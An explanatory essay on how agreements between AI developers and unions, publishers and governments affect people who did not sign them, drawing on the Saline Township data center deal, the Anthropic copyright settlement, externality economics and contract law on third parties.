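# Private deals between AI developers and organized interests, and the people they bind without consent

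## Who counts as bound by a deal they did not sign

AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train and sell general-purpose AI models, make agreements with unions, publishers, governments and one another. These agreements often affect people who had no part in negotiating them. What those people are owed depends partly on contract law, partly on labor and competition law, and partly on politics.

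On 11 March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions that represent more than 3 million workers. OpenAI committed money to apprenticeship training, and the two sides agreed to work together on labor standards, public policy and what NABTU (2026) calls "project entitlement", or getting permission to build. In April the federation named the partnership's first site, The Barn, a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, that will house a data center for Oracle and OpenAI.

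Union members gain most visibly. The Michigan project should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). The national training money is $1.5 million, according to *OpenAI Partners with Building Trades to Support AI Infrastructure Growth*, from the contractors' association GBCA. OpenAI gets skilled labor and a credible ally in town halls, where union officers are sometimes the only people to speak for a project, according to the Associated Press's *Data center demand is making bedfellows of construction unions, tech industry* (2026). Nonunion construction firms and their crews lose a chance at the work. No one in the negotiations represented the township's other residents or the local electric utility's customers.

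The union deal did not necessarily harm all of these absentees. Saline Township, which has 2,277 people, had already refused to rezone the land in September 2025. The developer, Related Digital, sued along with the landowners, and in October the township settled through a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. The township got $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for community investment and $8 million for fire services, as Planet Detroit (2025) reported. It settled five months before OpenAI and the unions announced anything, so a neighbor who objects to the building is mainly objecting to the settlement.

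It is disputed whether such projects would be built without the unions' cooperation. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told the Associated Press that the data centers would be built even without organized labor. Yet the president of Related Digital's parent company called Michigan's union workforce "a huge factor" in the choice of the Saline site. If McManus is right, the unions mainly changed who builds the data centers and on what terms.

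### Parties and nonparties

A party to an agreement is someone who signs it or authorizes another person to sign for them. A nonparty is someone who did neither but is affected by the agreement. Ordinarily a contract creates duties only for its parties. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this rule in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002): "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." An employee had promised to take any dispute with the restaurant chain to a private arbitrator. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued over his treatment, the company argued that his promise barred the agency from recovering back pay or damages for him. The Court disagreed because the agency had made no such promise.

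A judge's approval of a deal does not by itself change the rule. In the 1980s the city of Cleveland and the Vanguards, an organization of black and Hispanic firefighters, settled a discrimination suit by changing how the city awarded promotions. The union representing most of the firefighters objected, and its members had voted 660 to 89 against an earlier proposal. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986) the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who settle a lawsuit may not give up a third party's legal claims or impose duties on that party, and found that this settlement did neither. The union could still bring any claims it had, but it could not block the settlement, since that would let one objector force everyone else to keep litigating.

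Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, said this reasoning "verges on the pharisaical". The decree did not order the firefighters' union to do anything, but some firefighters would still lose promotions they would have won under the old system.

The majority was talking about rights, while Rehnquist was talking about harm. A person is legally bound by an agreement they did not sign when the law extends its effect to them, so that they lose a right or owe a duty under it. The disappointed firefighters had lost something of value but were not legally bound. Nearly every contract disappoints somebody, and few would survive if everyone they disappointed counted as bound and could withhold consent. But if only legal form mattered, signatories who drafted carefully could do a good deal of damage to outsiders. It is therefore better to define "bound" narrowly and ask separately how else a deal can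 hurt people.

### Four ways a deal reaches outsiders

**The law can extend a deal to people who did not sign it.** In July 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the copyright owners of pirated books. Under the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners who had never joined the suit gave up their past claims over the listed works unless they opted out, and only 350 validly did. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

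**Someone else controls the rights and licenses them.** News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let Meta use its content in AI products for up to $50 million a year (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). A freelancer who has assigned the copyright in her articles to a newspaper cannot withhold them from such a licence, nor can a novelist whose publisher holds the relevant rights in her book. Each is bound by her own earlier contract, which she may have signed before anyone thought of selling prose to AI companies.

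The April agreement provides for members of the 14 unions to build The Barn, which leaves a nonunion electrical contractor with little prospect of work there. Most construction workers are outside such a deal because they don't belong to a union. *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that only about 11% of American construction workers were union members in 2025. In commercial construction, which is the better comparison, an industry spokesperson told the Associated Press that the share is roughly a third.

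**The deal leaves outsiders with costs.** The utility DTE Energy contracted with Oracle to supply 1.4 gigawatts to the Saline site and asked the state for expedited approval (Michigan Public, 2025). Residents demanded more scrutiny because they feared that other customers would pay for new plants and lines if the data center left early.

This last example is the least settled. Consumer and environmental groups asked for a full hearing on DTE's claims about energy costs, according to NRDC's *Environmental Groups File for a Contested Case Hearing on Saline Data Center*, but the state approved the contracts quickly. OpenAI promised in *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) that the project will pay for its own energy and infrastructure and will not raise local electricity bills. That may well prove true, but OpenAI has a large interest in the project, and the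 electricity customers did not negotiate the promise. The loss of farmland and the vast construction site are harder to deny, at least for the people who live beside it.

Only the authors in the Anthropic settlement are legally bound by a deal that others made. Before it takes effect, they need notice, a chance to leave, a representative whose interests match theirs, and a judge who can refuse the deal, because afterwards their right is gone. These protections would not help the freelancer, because her publisher acted as an owner and not as her representative. Her protection has to come from the contract in which she gave up the rights, through a clause that reserves AI uses to her or gives her a share of the fee.

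The nonunion contractor never had a right to the job in Saline. An opt-out would not help him, and giving every losing bidder a veto would be absurd. His complaint has merit only if the signatories shut out competitors in a way that competition law forbids. A household near the site cannot opt out of the noise or the electric grid. It would benefit from a condition in the building permit, a payment, or a rule on electricity rates that makes whoever causes a cost pay it.

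One person can belong to more than one of these groups. A nonunion electrician who lives in Saline Township and buys power from DTE could lose out on the work, put up with the construction and worry about the power bill.

The legal protections follow the narrow meaning of "bound", so people who keep their legal rights may have no say in a deal. In the Anthropic case, the judge threw out objections from people whose books were not on the list, because people outside the class keep their claims and have no standing to object. A union partnership like OpenAI's takes no legal right from a neighbor or a nonunion worker, so no court has to hear from either before the parties sign.

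### Dissenters and onlookers

Sandra Boyd is an apprentice in a Columbus, Ohio, local of the electrical workers' union, the IBEW. She told Labor Notes that data centers make up 60% of the local's work and that the sites have almost no fully qualified electricians to train people like her (*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise*, 2026). She counts as a party to what her union signs because, by joining, she gave its officers authority to bargain for her. Her means of redress are the union's elections and its legal duties toward the people it represents.

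Those means may be weak in practice. Boyd is a pseudonym, used because union officers do not want members to criticize the projects in public. *Labor Notes*, a magazine for union activists, interviewed members of nine locals and found indignation over working conditions. The interviews are good evidence that some members dissent, but not of how many do. Many members have reason to be pleased. The Associated Press reported that one boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania went four years without a new apprentice, then had a class of more than 200.

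A nurse who opposes data centers is in a different position, even though her union may belong to the same federation as the electricians' union, the AFL-CIO. National Nurses United has endorsed a moratorium on building them, and no nurse authorized the building trades to speak for her. When a company presents a partnership with construction unions as a partnership with labor, it claims more consent than it has. "There is no single voice for labor," Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell, said in Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026).

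Some American workers fall between Boyd and the nurse. Under exclusive representation, a union that a majority chooses bargains for everyone in the bargaining unit, the group of jobs that the contract covers, whether or not they are members. A worker there who never joined the union did not sign the contract or authorize anyone to sign it for her, but it still governs her pay, so she is a nonparty who is legally bound.

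The people furthest from being bound by a deal are those who only have an opinion about it. About seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). Someone in Oregon who dislikes The Barn, buys no power from DTE and wants no work in Michigan has a preference about the outcome but no stake in the contract. A useful test is to ask what would change for that person, apart from their satisfaction, if the agreement did not exist. If nothing would, the place to press their view is an election.

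The same test separates losing a political fight from bearing the burden of a deal. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that OpenAI, Blackstone, SoftBank and several construction unions have formed an alliance to head off moratoriums on data centers, with first campaigns in seven states. The alliance may heavily outspend an Ohioan who wants a moratorium, but it takes no right from her. If a data center then goes up next door to her, she has a different kind of stake.

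Jobs lost to AI are a hard case for the test. Tyler Turner, the president of a union of office workers, has argued that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. An office worker whose employer replaces her with software running in Saline would suffer a real loss. But several separate decisions come between the construction agreement and her dismissal, including OpenAI's choice of what to sell and her employer's choice to buy it. It seems more accurate to say that she was affected by the AI industry than by the building contract.

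### The counterparts and the people they leave out

Who is left out of a deal depends a lot on who negotiates with the AI developer. Meta signed a national agreement with the building trades in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026). Unions also bargain over more than construction. The American Federation of Teachers, for instance, has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers in AI.

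| Counterpart | Usual subject of the deal | Usual absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Training money, union hiring, help with permits, lessons in AI tools | Nonunion workers, workers in jobs that AI may replace, neighbors of building sites, pupils and parents |
| Publishers | Fees for the use of articles and books in AI products, access to AI tools | Freelancers and authors who no longer hold the rights, small publishers without an offer |
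| Governments | Zoning, tax breaks, power supply, public agencies' use of AI models | Residents, electricity customers, taxpayers, neighboring towns |
| Other AI developers | Exchange of safety information, shared testing rules, limits on the pace of development | Users, smaller competitors, people exposed to the models' risks |

Residents are hard to place in the table. They elect the officials who make the deal, much as union members elect their officers, so they arguably authorized it. But a vote for a township board is weak consent to a deal that nobody had proposed at the time, and the board in Saline accepted its deal only after a developer sued it.

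Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked the court to let her into the case to undo the settlement, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The judge refused early in 2026, saying that the case was closed and the request had come months too late. A lawyer for the landowners and developers added that others had relied on the judgment, because the developers had paid the utility a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and $2 billion of equipment was on order, according to Planet Detroit. Haushalter challenged the ruling, arguing among other things that Michigan precedent allows people to intervene after judgment to protect substantial rights, The Sun Times News (2026) reported.

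Voters elsewhere in Michigan tried to recall at least 28 officials in eight communities over data centers, and apparently only one of those efforts reached the November ballot, according to *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026). That effort targeted Elaine Ferris, a city council member in Mason for 18 years, who says she cast the disputed vote to protect the city from data centers.

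## Why a deal can profit its signatories and still cause a net loss

People usually sign a contract because they expect to gain from it. If the contract affects nobody else, their combined gain is also society's gain. The two can differ when the deal has an externality, meaning an uncompensated cost or benefit to someone outside it. For example, if the signatories together gain 10 and outsiders lose 14, society has a net loss of 4.

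Such a deal might not last, because outsiders who stand to lose 14 could offer the signatories 12 to call it off, leaving both sides 2 better off than under the deal. This reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). It works well for two neighbors, but much less well when the losers are numerous, scattered or unaware of the deal.

### Coase's bargain

Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep a third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the third steer, and he will refuse only if it is worth more than that to him. The herd ends up the same size either way, and the law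 affects only who pays whom.

Coase argued that preventing this kind of harm to one party harms the other. Protecting a farmer's crops from a rancher's straying cattle, for example, means producing less meat. Stopping the data center at Saline would spare the neighbors but take jobs from apprentices, so we have to know which loss is larger before concluding that the project should stop.

The bargain depends on the parties knowing who holds which right. If the farmer doesn't know whether the cattle-raiser is liable, he can't tell whether to demand payment for the damage or offer payment to prevent it. Many small publishers and authors are in that position. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe lawsuits by creators against AI companies and doubt that society will soon agree on whether training on creators' work is fair use, a legal exception that allows copying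 without permission. A publisher without a licensing deal may not know whether it has a right it can sell.

Bargaining also has to cost nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, contact them, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbors may manage that in an afternoon, but Coase also discusses a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods along the line. It matters a great deal whether the law makes the railway pay for fires, only because the railway can't bargain for free with every landowner.

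The railway's bargain works only if every landowner takes part. If the railway deals with only half of them, it decides whether to run another train without considering the damage to the other half's woods. The requirement that everyone take part fails most plainly when affected people are absent from the negotiations, as Saline's residents were from those between OpenAI and the building trades.

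Even people who could take part may prefer to stay away. *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (Maskin, 1994) describes beekeepers whose bees pollinate every orchard in the area. An apple-grower who refuses to help pay for more bees gets nearly the same pollination as one who pays, so each grower is tempted to refuse. Similarly, a small publisher would benefit from a successful objection to a deal whether or not it had paid for the lawyer.

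Maskin nevertheless defended a modified version of Coase's view. The government could let beekeepers charge every grower who benefits the rate that the willing growers had negotiated, so nobody would gain by staying out of the negotiation. This rule is less comforting when the effect is harmful, because those who cause the harm could then charge all their victims for reducing it. Maskin also required that no party be big enough to have much market power, a condition that is hard to meet in a negotiation with OpenAI or Google.

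Finally, the parties need to know enough about each other. Maskin took up an objection that Joseph Farrell had raised in 1987. Suppose that extra bees are worth 10 to an apple-grower and cost the beekeeper 8. The grower doesn't know the beekeeper's cost and hopes for a good price, so he offers 7. The beekeeper refuses, and they miss a joint gain of 2. Maskin replied that the same thing happens with ordinary goods whenever one side has monopoly power, so externalities are not to blame. That is fair, but the bargain still fails. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem*, had pairs of people bargain and found significantly more inefficiency when they had private information. Those pairs were at least negotiating with each other, whereas someone outside a deal may not have seen its terms, or may learn of it only after the parties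 have signed.

### 140 small publishers

Suppose a large publisher licenses its archive to an AI developer, and the two gain $10 million between them. The developer's chatbot then answers questions that used to bring readers to 140 small publishers. Each of these loses $100,000, for a total of $14 million. To object, a small publisher would have to find the others, agree on a position with them and help pay for a lawyer, which would cost it $150,000. That is more than it would save even if the objection were certain to succeed, so none objects. The deal goes ahead, and the net loss is $4 million.

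Cheaper organizing might still not let the small publishers stop the deal. If they have no legal right to stop it, they have to pay the signatories at least 10 to drop it. That leaves at most 4 of the 14 they would lose to cover the cost of acting together, or less than 0.03 each. An organizing cost of 0.05 each would therefore be too high, even though it is less than the 0.1 each publisher would lose from the deal.

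If the right were reversed and the signatories needed the consent of every small publisher, they would have to pay out 14 to earn 10, and they would give up the plan. When bargaining is this expensive, the law determines whether the deal happens as well as who pays whom, as Coase said it would once bargaining had a cost.

A consent rule can also prevent deals that would produce a net gain. If each small publisher lost only 0.05, the deal would produce a net gain of 3, but the expense of collecting 140 consents could prevent it. Coase thought that doing nothing would often be the cheapest response to a harm, because government regulation also costs money and officials make mistakes. Letting one representative act for all 140 publishers would make objecting much cheaper, provided they could trust the representative.

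### One developer, two publishers

The 140 publishers lose because nobody negotiates with them. A developer can also do damage by negotiating with everybody, one at a time.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied how one party, the principal, contracts separately with several others, the agents, when each agent's welfare depends on the other agents' contracts as well as its own. Segal used this model to connect cases that economists had studied separately, including corporate takeovers, exclusive supply contracts and debt restructuring.

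In a simple game, two publishers each earn 10 if neither licenses its archive to a developer. If one signs, the developer's chatbot takes readers from both, but mostly from the publisher that refused. If both sign, the chatbot is good enough to take most of both publishers' readers. The table gives their earnings before any payment from the developer.

| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 9 |
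| **A signs** | A earns 9, B earns 4 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

The developer publicly offers two publishers, A and B, a fee of 3 each, and it gains 12 before fees if both sign. If B refuses, A earns 12 by signing (9 plus the fee) or 10 by refusing. If B signs, A earns 5 by signing (2 plus the fee) or 4 by refusing. A earns more by signing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both sign. Each publisher ends up with 5, half of what it had before. The developer pays out 6 and keeps 6. The three had 20 in total before the deals and have 16 afterward.

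The developer can profit even though the total shrinks because it only has to leave each publisher at least as well off as that publisher would be if it alone refused. That means leaving each with at least 4, not the original 10. Segal showed that with public offers, the most a principal can keep is the total for everyone minus what each agent would get by refusing alone. If neither publisher signs, that is 20 minus 20, or nothing. If both sign, it is 16 minus 8, and the developer could keep nearly all of that 8 by offering each publisher a little more than 2.

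Now suppose that a publisher that refuses keeps earning 10 whatever its rival does. The developer would have to pay each publisher 8, or 16 altogether, for something worth 12 to it, so it would make no offer. Segal proved more generally that when the principal commits to public offers and the contracts don't affect those who refuse, the outcome is the best one for the contracting parties as a group. This holds even if the signers hurt one another, because the principal has to compensate them for that harm and so takes it into account. With public offers, all the inefficiency comes from what the contracts do to refusers.

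Parties tend to sign too many contracts that hurt those who refuse and too few that help them. For example, a lender who forgives part of a struggling firm's debt makes repayment likelier for lenders who have forgiven nothing, so each lender has a reason to hold out. Segal showed this under some conditions, mainly that the parties' combined payoff depends only on how much the agents sign up for altogether. He also gave a counterexample in which that condition fails.

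In the two-publisher game, each publisher agreed to its own contract but not to its rival's, which caused most of its losses. The publishers could protect themselves by refusing together, since the developer would then have to pay 16 to win them both over. But each would need a binding promise from a competitor, which competition law might not allow.

Customers find it harder to refuse a deal together when there are more of them. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist with 100 customers and a possible competitor that needs 15 of them to operate efficiently. The monopolist can keep the competitor out by signing exclusive contracts with only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign expects no competitor to appear, so signing seems to cost nothing and the customer will do it for a very small payment. All 100 may then pay monopoly prices, including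 the 14 who never signed.

Segal also asked what would happen if the principal could make each contract depend on every agent's answer. The outcome would be efficient, meaning the total is as large as possible, but bad for the agents. In the two-publisher game, the developer would leave both publishers unsigned, which keeps the total at 20, and charge each of them 6. If one refused to pay, the developer would sign its rival, leaving the publisher that refused with 4. Each publisher would therefore pay and end up with 4, which is less than it gets under the inefficient deal. The scheme is less plausible with many agents. If each acceptance has some small chance of being lost, an agent among thousands can no longer believe that its own answer decides the outcome, and the inefficiency returns.

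### Offers that the others cannot see

In practice a developer may negotiate with each publisher privately. For this case, Segal assumed that an agent who receives a surprising offer still believes the others have received the usual ones.

Keeping the offers private doesn't protect the two publishers. If each believed that the other had no offer, the developer could buy both signatures for a little over 1 each and gain 12. An outcome in which neither signs therefore cannot last, but one in which both sign can, provided that one archive alone is worth no more than 10 to the developer.

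Private offers change the result when the principal's other deals can harm those who sign but not those who refuse. If offers are public, the principal can commit to a full set of contracts, so each signer knows what it is agreeing to. If offers are private, the principal can always make another deal at the expense of someone who has already signed, so the harm that matters is the harm to signers.

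In Segal's example, restated here in rounder numbers, a supplier sells to two firms, which resell the product. The retail price in cents is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. The firms' combined revenue is highest when each sells 25 units at 50 cents and earns $12.50. But once the first firm has bought its 25 units, the supplier and the second firm can do better by trading 37.5. The price then falls to 37.5 cents. The second firm's revenue rises by $1.56, which it can share with the supplier, but the first firm's revenue falls by $3.13. The first firm expects this and will pay the supplier less. In equilibrium, each firm buys about 33 units, and their combined revenue drops from $25 to about $22.

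Shoppers benefit from this because they get more units at a lower price. Segal's "inefficiency" counts only the people who take part in the contracting. He noted that his measure has no moral weight when a contract affects others, such as consumers. An earlier draft of *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1997) also gave the example of a firm's employees in a takeover. The same caution applies to the two publishers, because the fall from 20 to 16 leaves out their readers. If readers gain more than 4 from the chatbot, society as a whole gains.

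### Making a newcomer pay

A contract can also take money from a firm that has not yet entered the market. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 how a fee that the customer owes for leaving early can do this.

Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to a newspaper company, and an established developer can supply it at a cost of 50. A rival may appear later, and its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. Without a contract, a rival with a cost below 50 wins the newspaper's business by charging just under 50. This happens half the time, and the rest of the time the developer charges 100. On average, the newspaper and the developer each gain 25.

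Now the two sign a contract before any rival appears, with a price of 75 and a fee of 50 if the customer leaves. The customer will switch only to a rival that charges 25 or less, since the fee brings its total to 75. It pays 75 either way, so it is still 25 ahead. The developer earns 25 if the customer stays and 50 if it leaves, an average of 31.25, which is 6.25 more than it made without the contract.

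The extra money comes from the rival, which must now charge 25 to win a customer it could have won at 50. A rival with a cost of 30 or 40 stays out of the market, although it could do the work more cheaply than the developer. The rival's average profit falls by about 9.4, and the three together lose about 3.1.

Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that this result disappears if the signatories can renegotiate. When a rival with a cost of 30 appears, the developer earns more by cutting the fee to 40 than by insisting on 50. The rival can then charge 35, so the customer still pays 75 in total, and the developer collects 40 instead of the 25 it would have earned by keeping the customer.

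Exit fees can also legitimately protect a supplier that has spent money on serving a particular customer. But Spier and Whinston found that when such investments are possible, the parties again set excessive fees, even if they can renegotiate. Their result also assumes that the rival has market power and that the parties can observe the supplier's cost but cannot prove it to a court.

*Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) finds that when each customer is too small to affect whether a rival enters, an established seller can profit by using exit fees to keep the rival out, however much more efficient the rival is. Banning the fees benefits consumers, and it raises total welfare unless the rival is only slightly more efficient than the seller.

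### Bargaining over layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) asked in *The AI Layoff Trap* whether private bargaining could stop firms from replacing too many workers with AI. In their model, several identical firms sell the same product, and the firms' workers are also among their customers. A firm that replaces a worker saves most of the wage, but the worker then spends less, and all the firms share the lost sales.

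In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a worker earns 100 and an AI system does the same work for 30, so replacing the worker saves the firm 70. The worker gets back 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's product, so the industry loses 35 in sales. With seven firms in the industry, the one that replaced the worker bears 5 of that loss and its rivals bear 30. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, which keeps firms from replacing everybody. At the rate Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume this difficulty rises, each firm automates 65% of its jobs whatever the others do, though all of them would make more profit if they stopped at 35%.

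If a union at one of these firms, or at all of them, wins severance pay, automation becomes more expensive and displaced workers have more to spend. With severance at 20% of the wage, the gap between what firms do and what would suit them jointly shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21. It closes only if severance replaces everything the workers would otherwise lose. The rest of the damage falls on the owners of rival firms, through lower sales. A union has no reason to bargain on their behalf, and workers who keep their jobs at the rival firms have lost nothing they could demand compensation for. A firm and its workers can therefore reach an agreement that satisfies both but leaves most of this loss in place.

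The rival firms could bargain with one another instead. If five of the seven agreed to limit themselves, they would automate 45% of their jobs while the other two stayed at 65%. An agreement among all seven to automate only 35% would do the most good, but each firm would want to break it. A firm that went back to 65% would raise its profits by 4.5% of its original wage bill and cost its six rivals twice that amount in total.

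Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas gave three more reasons why such a pact would fail. In an industry with many firms, each one does too little damage to be worth negotiating with. The firms can't see how many jobs a rival has automated. Retaliation also won't undo the change once a rival has rebuilt its business around AI.

Some of these obstacles look harder to overcome than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated task, set at 30% of the wage in the example, and they think a tax authority could measure automation from payroll and purchasing records. If so, an official monitor could use the same records to enforce a pact, and penalties could make cheating unprofitable. Getting every firm to join would still be hard, and an agreement among rivals to limit automation could violate antitrust law. A tax doesn't require every firm's agreement, though Faivre and Cen, who discuss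 several kinds of AI tax, warn that the taxed activity may be hard to measure or may move elsewhere.

The argument also depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers in earlier waves of layoffs suffered large, lasting losses of income.

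### Losses that arrive through prices

The rival firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* lose money because the price of their product falls. An effect on outsiders that works only through prices is called a pecuniary externality, and the traditional view is that it doesn't justify intervention. If a new bakery makes bread cheaper, the old bakery loses sales, but its customers save money. For small price changes in a well-functioning market, sellers lose exactly what buyers gain, so there is no net loss.

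*The AI Layoff Trap* is vulnerable to this objection. In its basic model, firms make as many goods after automating as before. When demand falls, the price falls too, so customers who still have their incomes get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in money, which leaves out that saving. They acknowledge this omission in a version of the model where AI also produces more than the workers it replaces. They also assume at first that owners spend nothing on the industry's product. Whatever the owners buy elsewhere benefits other sellers, who are not included in the model.

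Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, accepted the traditional view that gains and losses from price changes cancel in an ideal economy. They argued that this holds only if people can insure themselves against every risk that matters and know what they are buying. In real economies, where people often can't do both, price changes cause real losses, and some tax or subsidy could usually make everyone better off.

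Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) pointed out in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* that nobody can buy insurance on their earning ability, and businesses can't insure their profits. For example, a translator can't buy a policy that pays out if AI halves the price of translation.

Lee and Zeckhauser worked out an example in which two groups make different goods and trade them. Each group has good times when the other has bad ones. Extra output from the lucky group would make its product cheaper just when the unlucky group most needed the help, but each producer takes prices as given and ignores this effect, so everyone takes too little risk. If they all took more, everyone's expected welfare would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106 on the example's scale. The gain is tiny, but the example was only meant to show that the loss can exist. In a second example people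 take too much risk, so the theory doesn't predict whether people will take too much or too little.

Poor information has a similar effect. Greenwald and Stiglitz considered buyers who know the average quality of what is on sale but can't judge individual items. Suppose readers can't tell careful reporting from cheap machine-written text. When the price falls, the careful reporters, who have higher costs, are the first to leave. Average quality drops, and the readers who remain get worse articles, without anyone else gaining what they lose.

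Greenwald and Stiglitz's argument may apply too broadly. They wrote that markets are incomplete and information imperfect in practically all economies, so almost any deal that changes a price could count as inefficient, which doesn't help in choosing which deals to worry about. They showed that a tax or subsidy could improve matters but set aside whether a real government would choose the right one. Their argument also doesn't give a losing competitor a right to stop a deal. Using it against a particular AI agreement would require evidence from that market, for example that writers can't insure their income or that readers can't judge quality.

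Whether the deal causes a net loss depends on what the 140 small publishers' loss of 14 consists of. If readers save 5 because the chatbot is cheaper than a subscription, that saving counts too, and the deal produces a net gain of 1. If readers save nothing and some towns lose their only local reporter, the true loss is more than 14.

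## What contract law offers to outsiders

People harmed by a deal may want to challenge it in court, but a contract ordinarily gives outsiders no rights, just as it imposes no duties on them. American law allows some exceptions. An outsider can sue to enforce a promise that the signatories made for her benefit, or sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for harm the deal did to her. She can also hope that a judge will refuse to enforce the deal because it violates public policy. Most people harmed by an AI deal would not succeed by any of these routes.

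### Enforcing someone else's promise

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, only the people who made a contract could enforce it. *Contracts in the Real World* traces the change to an 1859 case, *Lawrence v. Fox*. Holly, who owed money to Lawrence, lent the same amount to Fox, and Fox promised to repay it to Lawrence. The court let Lawrence sue Fox, although the two had no agreement with each other.

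According to Schwartz and Scott (2015) in *Third Party Beneficiaries and Contractual Networks*, courts now ask whether the signatories "intended" to benefit the particular outsider who is suing. It isn't enough that she would have gained if they had kept the contract. Parella (2022) reports in *Contractual Stakeholderism* that courts recognized a beneficiary in only 35% of the claims Schwartz and Scott studied.

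Parella describes a failed claim by workers at factories that supplied Wal-Mart from China, Bangladesh and other countries. Wal-Mart's contracts set labor standards for its suppliers and let it inspect the factories. The workers said Wal-Mart had neglected to inspect, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the standards. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled against them. Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect but never promised to use it, so the workers had no promise to enforce.

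Outsiders to AI deals face the same difficulty. OpenAI and the building trades promised nothing to a nonunion electrician, and a developer that licenses a large publisher's archive promises nothing to small publishers. A household in Saline comes closer to having a claim. If a contract with the utility repeated OpenAI's public promise about local electricity bills, a customer could argue that the signatories meant the promise to benefit her. But Schwartz and Scott found that courts refuse relief when the signatories could identify the group that would benefit but not each of its members, and people regularly move in and out of a utility's territory. The signatories can also write that no outsider may enforce the contract. Lawyers who draft corporate acquisitions generally do this, even for terms that are supposed to protect employees.

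Even a successful third-party beneficiary can only make the signatories keep their promise. That remedy doesn't help the small publishers, who lose readers because the developer and the large publisher do what they agreed to do.

### Refusing to enforce the deal

A judge may refuse to enforce a contract term if a statute makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against the term clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The party arguing against enforcement is usually a signatory who has broken the contract and wants to avoid paying damages. An outsider can benefit from the ruling but normally has to wait for a signatory to want to get out of the contract.

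Hoffman and Hwang (2021), in *The Social Cost of Contract*, treat the public as an implicit party to every contract, because it bears some of the costs. They wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people went ahead with weddings and conferences partly for fear of losing their deposits. Hoffman and Hwang describe three tools for protecting the public:

- Legislators can put a subject off limits, as they have done with the sale of human organs.
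- Regulators can negotiate with the parties before a deal closes. When United and Continental merged in 2010, the Justice Department feared a loss of competition at Newark airport, and Continental agreed to lease 36 takeoff and landing slots there to Southwest.
- Judges can refuse to enforce a contract, interpret it generously or adjust its terms.

Hoffman and Hwang generally prefer rules made in advance, because lawsuits are slow, expensive and hard to predict. They turn to judges for contracts that looked harmless when they were signed and became dangerous later.

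In September 1916, for example, the Connecticut Fair Association broke a contract with Walter Hanford, who was to supply the infants for a baby show. Polio was spreading, and a hall full of babies would have been dangerous. Hanford sued, but the court refused to award damages because the contract endangered public health. In 1974 an Alaska court excused a contractor who had stopped hauling rock across a frozen lake after two drivers fell through the ice and died.

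Two other cases concern promises of silence. An Ohio teacher who had molested pupils left his job under a confidential settlement. A school board member later told the teacher's new employer about his past, and the teacher's estate sued. In 1988 an appeals court held the confidentiality clause void. In a Connecticut case from 2000, a hospital promised a nurse not to reveal that it had fired him, then told his new employer about the serious errors that led to the firing. The judge worried about patients, who had no one representing them in the negotiations, but upheld the promise "[u]nhappily" because a statute protected the privacy of employment records. A clause that hid an AI developer's safety failure from its customers would raise a similar conflict, and the outcome might again depend on a statute.

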